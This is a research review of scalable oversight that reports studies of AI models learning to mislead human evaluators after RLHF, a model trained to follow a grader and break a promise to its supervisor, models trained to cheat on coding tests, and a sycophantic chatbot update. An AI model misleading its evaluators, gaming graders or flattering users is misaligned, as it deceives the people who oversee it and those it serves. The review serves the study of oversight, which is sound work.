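A model's own mistakes could produce this pattern, because one false alarm fails a whole summary under the strict rule but barely changes an average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences. The models disagreed with that person on roughly 10% to 29% of them, and a proof in the paper shows that this is too few to explain the pattern. A second check covered 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that had passed as faithful. Of these, 61 were unsupported.

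The errors are real, but the correlations don't show why annotators accept them. Suppose an annotator follows the strict rule of rejecting any summary with an unsupported sentence, but notices each such sentence only 40% of the time. They will reject 40% of summaries with one unsupported sentence and 78% of those with three. Rejections will therefore rise with the number of unsupported sentences, much as they would if the annotator were averaging. Clearer instructions would help an annotator who is too lenient, but not one who overlooks errors. Asking for a verdict on each sentence should help both.

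### Training models to pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how such errors affect training. They asked whether a model trained to win approval gets better at its task or only at convincing people that it has succeeded.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote code to solve a problem. The reference labels for the reading task came from readers without a time limit, and those for the programming task came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

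Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's evaluations of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from users' choices between chatbots. They had too few human labels to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

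Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code on tests they wrote. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
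|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns give the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. It rose by about 24 percentage points in both reading experiments and 18 in programming. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

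Less careful checking doesn't explain the rise in accepted wrong outputs either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. The evaluators' notes suggest that the outputs had changed. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the untrained one sometimes argued for both sides. One incorrect program passed all four tests that a student wrote for it but only 26.8% of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for true correctness, accuracy improved and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

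### A dispute about the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut the stories so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It didn't give the reward models the story at all. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can earn more reward only by sounding better.

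A follow-up experiment repeated the training with the general reward model but gave the full story to both the model and its grader. It also used a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When the stories were cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement.

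Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the errors left in their more accurate model would also be harder to spot. They report that the original researchers defended the restricted information as part of a realistic design, because people with little time can't check everything. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the story from the grader but a weaker one for withholding it from the model, because scalable oversight is mainly concerned with models with more knowledge than their graders.

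The programming experiment has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not retrain the model. A larger limitation is that the reward came from two simple tests, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained against an incomplete check can learn to get past similar checks by people, but not how often this happens when developers train on approval in a well-built system.

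### Does the model follow the user or the grader?

A model can learn to write convincing arguments without any concept of a grader. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like an intent-aligned one, so comparing its outputs with annotations can't distinguish the two.

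The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model believes:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents. They state, for example, that an automatic grader prefers code with single quotation marks while users prefer double ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
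3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model is following the grader. The two preferences have to conflict because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might then recognise a test. In one transcript where the prompt did state them, a model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward it.

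To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, though less than the original model did.

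They then studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four points in a training run that included no safety training. During the run, the model became more likely to follow the grader over other parties, but its preferences among those other parties changed little. The most striking results came from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but needs that tool to finish the job. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

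| Point in training | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version would have looked honest to a grader that rewarded honesty, but it lost most of that honesty when it believed the grader wanted something else. This is a failure of intent alignment by Christiano's definition, even though the model might score well with any given grader. Such a model could also reproduce a grader's known mistakes on purpose, which is worse than absorbing them as a habit.

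The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may have changed the models in other ways, since most versions broke fewer promises after reading them than before. The grader was also automatic, so the results don't show that models treat human annotators the same way. Two models from another laboratory, trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tests, provide some independent support. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

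### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, citing risks to users' mental health among its concerns. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains what went wrong.

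During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

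The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Several things changed at once in this episode, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings. Still, it illustrates why the trial with users was a poor safeguard. The new reward and the trial both measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please them would do well on both. The expert testers had only an impression to set against those results. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let such concerns block a release even when the trial results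 looked good.

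## Sandwiching: non-experts supervise, experts score

A trial like the one OpenAI ran for its GPT-4o update needs judges who can tell a good answer from a pleasing one. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment with such judges, called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are at some task, and experts then score the result. The name refers to the model's capability, which falls between that of the non-experts and the experts.

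### Roles and rules

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but can't reliably do it or check it without help. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but doesn't reliably use it as people want. The experts can judge the result and make an honest effort to do so.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. In the shop's case, the owner would try to get a working script from a model, and a programmer would then test it.

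A full experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a task on which experts do well, non-experts do poorly and the model falls in between.
2. They bar the non-experts from expert help, including anything that experts have already written on the subject.
3. The non-experts apply an oversight protocol, such as cross-examining the model, until they are convinced that it performs well.
4. Experts score the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision.
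5. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers revise the protocol and try again.

The ban on expert help matters because supervisors of a model that outperforms every expert will have no expert to ask. They will need a protocol that works on the first attempt, since nobody could tell them afterwards that the model had misled them. In the experiment, the experts catch such mistakes before they cause harm.

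The design works best on questions of fact, because on matters of taste an expert's score may show only that experts and non-experts have different preferences.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and already known answers replaced the experts. The researchers hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each set of questions. The MMLU questions came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The QuALITY questions were about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. All the questions had four answer options.

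The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Each participant answered 100 questions with its help and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
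| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored about ten points or more above both people alone and the model alone. Their scores on the gap-recovered scale were roughly 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY. The MMLU figure is approximate because the benchmark's makers assumed that a committee of specialists would score 90%.

Participants developed some sensible ways to question the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on isolated facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some started a new conversation for each answer option and asked whether it was true or false, so that an earlier answer could not influence a later one. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for that quotation in the story.

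However, the model's help raised participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their 75% accuracy. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. A supervisor would be most likely to act on these answers without checking further.

Bowman and colleagues also departed from the design in ways that probably made the task easier. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which could teach them when to trust the model, and future supervisors would not have this feedback. The effect was probably small, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher alone than the others (84%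 on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Both had beaten the model without its help, so the model was not "sandwiched" in their case, but excluding them makes it harder to see when help from a model adds nothing.

### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

A simpler strategy could produce what looks like successful supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment's conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examination had helped people on MMLU, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

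Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Conversation length can't prove this, because people presumably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Long conversations could therefore accompany wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could be enough to explain the MMLU score. Suppose people know some answers for certain and guess the rest from four options. To score 57% on MMLU, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they give those answers and accept the model's answers to the rest, which are right 57% of the time, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%. The real participants scored 75%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, five points below the real score, which fits the suggestion that people did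 something more useful there, such as checking quotations.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not people know the answer to a question. If it was less accurate when they didn't know, deferring to it alone would have produced a lower score, and the participants' questioning must have helped.

Deference becomes less useful as models improve. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability m, a person who follows this strategy is right with probability k + (1 − k)m. The advantage over the model alone is therefore k(1 − m). With k at 43%, it shrinks quickly:

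| Model's accuracy | Person who defers when unsure | Advantage over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

Even this is optimistic, because a better model will probably make most of its remaining mistakes on questions that people can't answer either. If the model knows everything they know, their advantage is zero. Harder questions also shrink that advantage by reducing k.

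A more basic problem is that when people defer to a model's answer, they aren't supervising it. They would accept every mistake outside their own knowledge, including any the model made on purpose. A protocol therefore has to show that it helps people notice errors on questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

### Doing worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with such questions. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes both in full. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The instructions recommended the methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

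The researchers tested the model beforehand, then gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it hadn't. Alone, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the model's help they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they could have scored by copying its original answers.

Participants scored four points below the model because they doubted it when it was right. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they missed about 103 of the 576 that it had got right. The model may have caused part of this loss, because its answers could change from one conversation to the next. In 20 of the 72 successes, it simply gave the right answer when the participant asked.

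In another 40 of the 72, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This is evidence that questioning can expose errors on unfamiliar subjects, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. If a model kept giving the same false account, whether through error or deception, the questioner would find no contradictions.

Half the participants had also read two arguments by the model before talking to it, one for each option. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall. Those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate on questions the model had originally got wrong, without a matching loss on questions it had got right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question the model had got wrong, so the result needs repeating.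 It suggests that reading a case for the other answer makes people less likely to follow a model's mistake, which is part of the idea behind debate.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in Study 1 spent only about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered similar subjects, with Lojban translation in place of grammar. Participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from GPT-4 and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

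Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants, so the guidance did not help. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much good guidance would help.

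More worryingly, people's confidence rose when they read the model's answer, and on average it rose again after they had done their research, even when the answer was wrong. In the second wave of the study, a bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In their notes, participants often described finding nothing that contradicted the model and taking this as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

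Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after researching it can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should then be 81% confident. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because confidence in the exposed ones drops to zero. An average rise therefore suggests that people missed or misread the evidence against the model. It could also mean that they trusted the model too little when they first read its answer, so some of the increase was justified. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, which supports this second explanation.

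Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, the same as people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten got almost 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while another two scored below 60%. Reading the model's answers may have brought everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. The comparison can't establish this, because it included only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned to it.

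Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new protocol with open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it favours. This is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy, where the model is assigned the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always defers to it therefore scores only 50%. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. The comparison also matters because supervisors often know, or can guess, what a model would claim. For example, someone deciding whether a capable model is trustworthy will expect it to claim that it is, and may start out believing it.

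### When the user hasn't said what they want

All these questions had a correct answer that didn't depend on who asked. The shop owner's request was different because it left out which address to keep. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted sandwiching to this kind of problem. A non-expert who wants a website gives only a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A model then has to write a detailed specification that matches the features the person has in mind. The score is the share of those hidden requirements that the specification meets.

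Their method replaces open conversation with a structured series of choices:

1. The system divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions, such as how to display search results.
2. For each decision, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care".
3. It summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining questions.
4. When no questions are left, a model writes the specification from all the recorded preferences.

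Users therefore only have to recognise what they want, rather than think of it and describe it. Zhou and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that wrote a specification from the short request alone.

| Model | No interaction | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
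| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, based on Gemini's scores of 0.359 with conversation and 0.554 with structured questions. But Gemini scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so the gain over no interaction was 19%. The 54% figure also depends on how one combines the scores for the five parts of the specification. A plain average gives Gemini 0.40 for conversation and 0.53 for structured questions, a gain of about 31%. For Claude, structured questions beat no interaction by only 0.021. GPT-5 has the strongest result, with a gain of 39% over no interaction and 33% over conversation.

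For two of the three models, ordinary conversation led to worse specifications than no conversation. Asking users more questions is therefore not enough, and the form of the questions seems to matter. In a further test on two parts of the specification, asking users only closed questions helped moderately, and carrying their earlier answers forward through the tree added a larger gain.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. The test set contained 37 real websites. Zhou and colleagues collected each site's visible features, had language models write a specification from them, and treated that specification as what the user wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user with the specification in its prompt. A Qwen model judged how many of the requirements each new specification met.

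The simulated user is the weakest substitute. Two human annotators who had read the same intended specification agreed on 72% of 272 questions. Zhou and colleagues used the answers on which the annotators agreed as the standard, and the simulated user matched 68% of those. This is a weaker result than the similar percentages suggest, because the simulated user differed from people on about a third of the questions where the annotators agreed. It also had a complete document to consult, whereas a real user may not have decided how search results should look until someone asks, and might then choose whatever the system recommends.

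Treating a finished website as a record of what its owner intended creates a similar problem, because the site's features include compromises and habits of web design as well as things the owner wanted. A model that knows what recipe sites usually contain can therefore score well without learning anything about this user. That may partly explain why Claude reached 0.597 from the short request alone.

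The evidence for the judge is somewhat stronger. On 80 evaluations, it agreed with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87% to 90% of the time, and human annotators found only 0.5% of the scoring criteria unreasonable. But the models could share the same mistakes, and reviewing the criteria doesn't check how the judge applied them. Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the specifications. Human judges scored the sites that ran and, like the model judge, found that the new method's sites met more of the requirements, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely a quirk of the model judge.

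Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten projects. The specifications improved as this person answered more questions, but the study did not compare the system with ordinary conversation, and the researchers had supplied the requirements. The study is good evidence that structured questions can extract a detailed intention that already exists. Whether they help people who are still forming an intention remains untested.

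Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model to ask better questions. Rewarding it only for avoiding "don't care" answers raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward for matching the hidden specification raised the score to 0.559. The second reward uses information that sandwiching withholds until the end, so only the first gain of 0.009 counts as improvement under non-expert supervision.

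### Finding the error, not just rejecting the answer

A non-expert can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. If the shop owner rejects the script because it looks too long, without noticing the problem with missing dates, an experiment that records only accept or reject will count this as a success, even though the same reasoning would fail on another script.

To test for this, researchers need flawed solutions in which experts have marked the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) supplies them in five sets:

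| Set | What it contains | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical exam questions, with experts' notes on the errors | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions to graduate-level science questions, and flawed ones written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed step-by-step solutions to problems that apply theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 |
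| CELS | Answers on law, surgery and Lojban, with every sentence marked | 372 |

Recchia and colleagues asked language models to decide whether each solution was flawed and to identify the error in the flawed ones. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest material was a set of arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these, and human experts did so for 26%. A right conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder for both people and models to notice.

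In a sandwiching experiment, researchers could ask non-experts to name the error in a model's answer before and after using a protocol. If people rejected more answers with the protocol but didn't explain more errors correctly, it might be making them more suspicious without making them better at checking. In Study 2 of *Confirmation Bias*, where each question had two options, asking participants to mark errors would also have shown whether those who rejected the model's answer had found its mistake or guessed.

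The sets have some weaknesses as tests. Models or experts inserted many of the errors deliberately, and these errors may differ from those a model makes unprompted or would use to mislead a supervisor. A Claude model also decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, so its judgement affects the scores.

The expert labels also vary in reliability. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified the marked error only 34% of the time, while the best model did so 80% of the time. The labels came from several clinicians, so a panel might have done better than this one person. Still, the choice of experts can greatly affect the result, since an experiment that used this clinician alone to score the non-experts at the end would have marked many correct explanations as wrong.

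Leading models of 2025 already matched or exceeded the human baselines on most of these sets, so experts no longer form the upper layer of the sandwich for such models. Researchers can still use the sets with weaker models, or with known answers in place of experts. An experiment on the strongest models of late 2026 would need harder problems and another way to establish which answers are wrong.

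## Giving annotators help from a model

People who can't find the fault in a model's answer may still recognise it once someone points it out. OpenAI researchers therefore trained models to write critiques, short notes that each name a fault in an output, and showed these notes to annotators. If the shop's annotator had read that the script fails when a customer has no date, they would have known which line to question. A critique can describe a fault that isn't there, so critiques improve labels only if annotators can tell real faults from invented ones.

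### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Annotators then listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen, which they could adopt with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

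Annotators who saw critiques reported about 50% more faults. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for annotators working alone. They might have become more careful, or they might have believed whatever the model told them. The planted flaws help separate these explanations, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong and could check every critique.

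| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of the annotator's criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Annotators found more real faults with the model's help, but they also made more invalid criticisms. The last two rows work out to about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help and 0.39 with it.

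Reward models usually learn from choices between outputs, and a model's help was less clearly useful for making those choices. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues gave annotators critiques while they compared answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined view of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. This measure may have hidden some of the benefit, since an annotator who acted on a fault the five had missed would be marked wrong.

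### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code. They trained it with RLHF, mostly on code with known bugs:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
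3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing which of them found the bug. These rankings train the reward model.

The labels are more reliable when they concern a known bug. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or because the bugs were very hard.

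The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and an earlier annotator had caught. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unassisted people in 63% of comparisons, and preferred reviews by people working with CriticGPT to those of unassisted people in 60%. These teams were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer invented bugs, though still more than unassisted people did. The people mostly helped by deleting false or trivial comments, and less often by adding their own.

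A critic model that reports more bugs catches more real ones but also invents more. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading about invented bugs. The researchers could adjust the balance between caught and invented bugs, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

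CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated as flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted criticisms they should have rejected.

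In the most direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. The researchers knew the answer from a set of tests. Disappointingly, an early version of the critic did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each problem, so a critic with more computing power might have done better. Still, finding more bugs in ordinary code evidently doesn't guarantee better choices between difficult programs.

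Critic models have since appeared in products. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes one that Google added to its coding agent Jules in August 2025. The critic reviews every proposed change before the user sees the code, so no person has to evaluate its criticisms first.

### Letting the model label what it is sure of

If a model reviews outputs better than most annotators, developers could have it label most outputs and give people only the cases that are hard for it. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on the task of deciding whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate.

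Researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The model did this 50 times per sentence, and they discarded badly formatted attempts. The majority verdict became the model's label, and the share of attempts that agreed became its confidence. If 24 of 33 usable attempts produced the verdict "accurate", the model's label was "accurate" and its confidence was 73%.

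The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single annotators, recruited online and working without its help, were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote without explaining the difference, but either figure is below the model's.) On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the annotators' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the annotators' labels for those sentences gives the following totals, rounded to whole sentences:

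| | Sentences | Model correct | Annotators correct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | not used | 1,513 |
| Confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain equals the share of sentences that people label, multiplied by their lead over the model on those sentences. Here, the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. People can therefore improve the result even when they are worse than the model overall, as long as the model's confidence shows where they are better.

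The model also made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it kept, which limits how much this division can help. Even if people had labelled the other 280 perfectly, the total would have been only 93.5%. The study measures confidence by how consistently the model gives the same verdict, so a mistake it makes on every attempt gets high confidence and no annotator checks it.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. A range of cut-offs below 74% beat the model alone, so the exact choice wasn't critical. A test on new sentences would show how much of the gain remains.

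### What annotators should see

The researchers next gave annotators help on the difficult sentences. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The researchers counted annotators as over-relying on the model if, on sentences where its verdict was wrong, its help made them less accurate than unassisted people.

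| What annotators saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Annotators who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where the model was right, which raised their overall accuracy by 9 points. But they lost about 16 points where it was wrong, which offset 6.5 of those 9 points. Quotations alone helped less when the model was right but did no harm when it was wrong.

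How the researchers chose what to display helps explain this. From the model's many attempts, they showed the best-scoring one that agreed with its majority verdict, so when the verdict was wrong, annotators read a tidy argument for the wrong answer. Annotators had to draw their own conclusions from the quotations, which were copied word for word from websites and could contain the right answer even when the model's conclusion was wrong.

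Showing annotators that the model had low confidence didn't stop them from relying on it too much. Its confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, yet when its verdict was wrong, annotators who saw the verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unassisted ones. Those who saw only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. On-screen warnings that the model could be mistaken didn't prevent over-reliance either. In a repeat of the experiment with reasoning and verdicts, a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of accurate annotators also failed to prevent it.

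Verdicts would be more useful on easier sentences, where the model is usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, adding the reasoning and verdict would work better than quotations alone once the model was right on more than about 74% of sentences. Above about 76%, though, the model alone would be more accurate than the people reading its verdicts, so there is almost no range in which it makes sense to ask people and also show them the model's verdicts.

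The evidence that verdicts mislead annotators is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. The fall in accuracy from reasoning and verdicts was highly significant (p < 0.001) and appeared again in the repeat with bonuses. The six-point gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006. With bonuses, the gain was 3.5 points and not significant.

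### How practice changed the results

The ten experiments collected too few labels per sentence for reliable majority votes, so the researchers asked more people to label the difficult sentences using search results and quotations, and allowed earlier participants to return. The new majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. Adding the 1,513 that the model got right gives about 1,750, or 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

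The quotations probably don't account for the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. On the 280 sentences, the majority vote had improved by 13 points since the first experiment, more than twice the gain from quotations among single annotators in separate groups. Many of the later annotators had probably done the task before.

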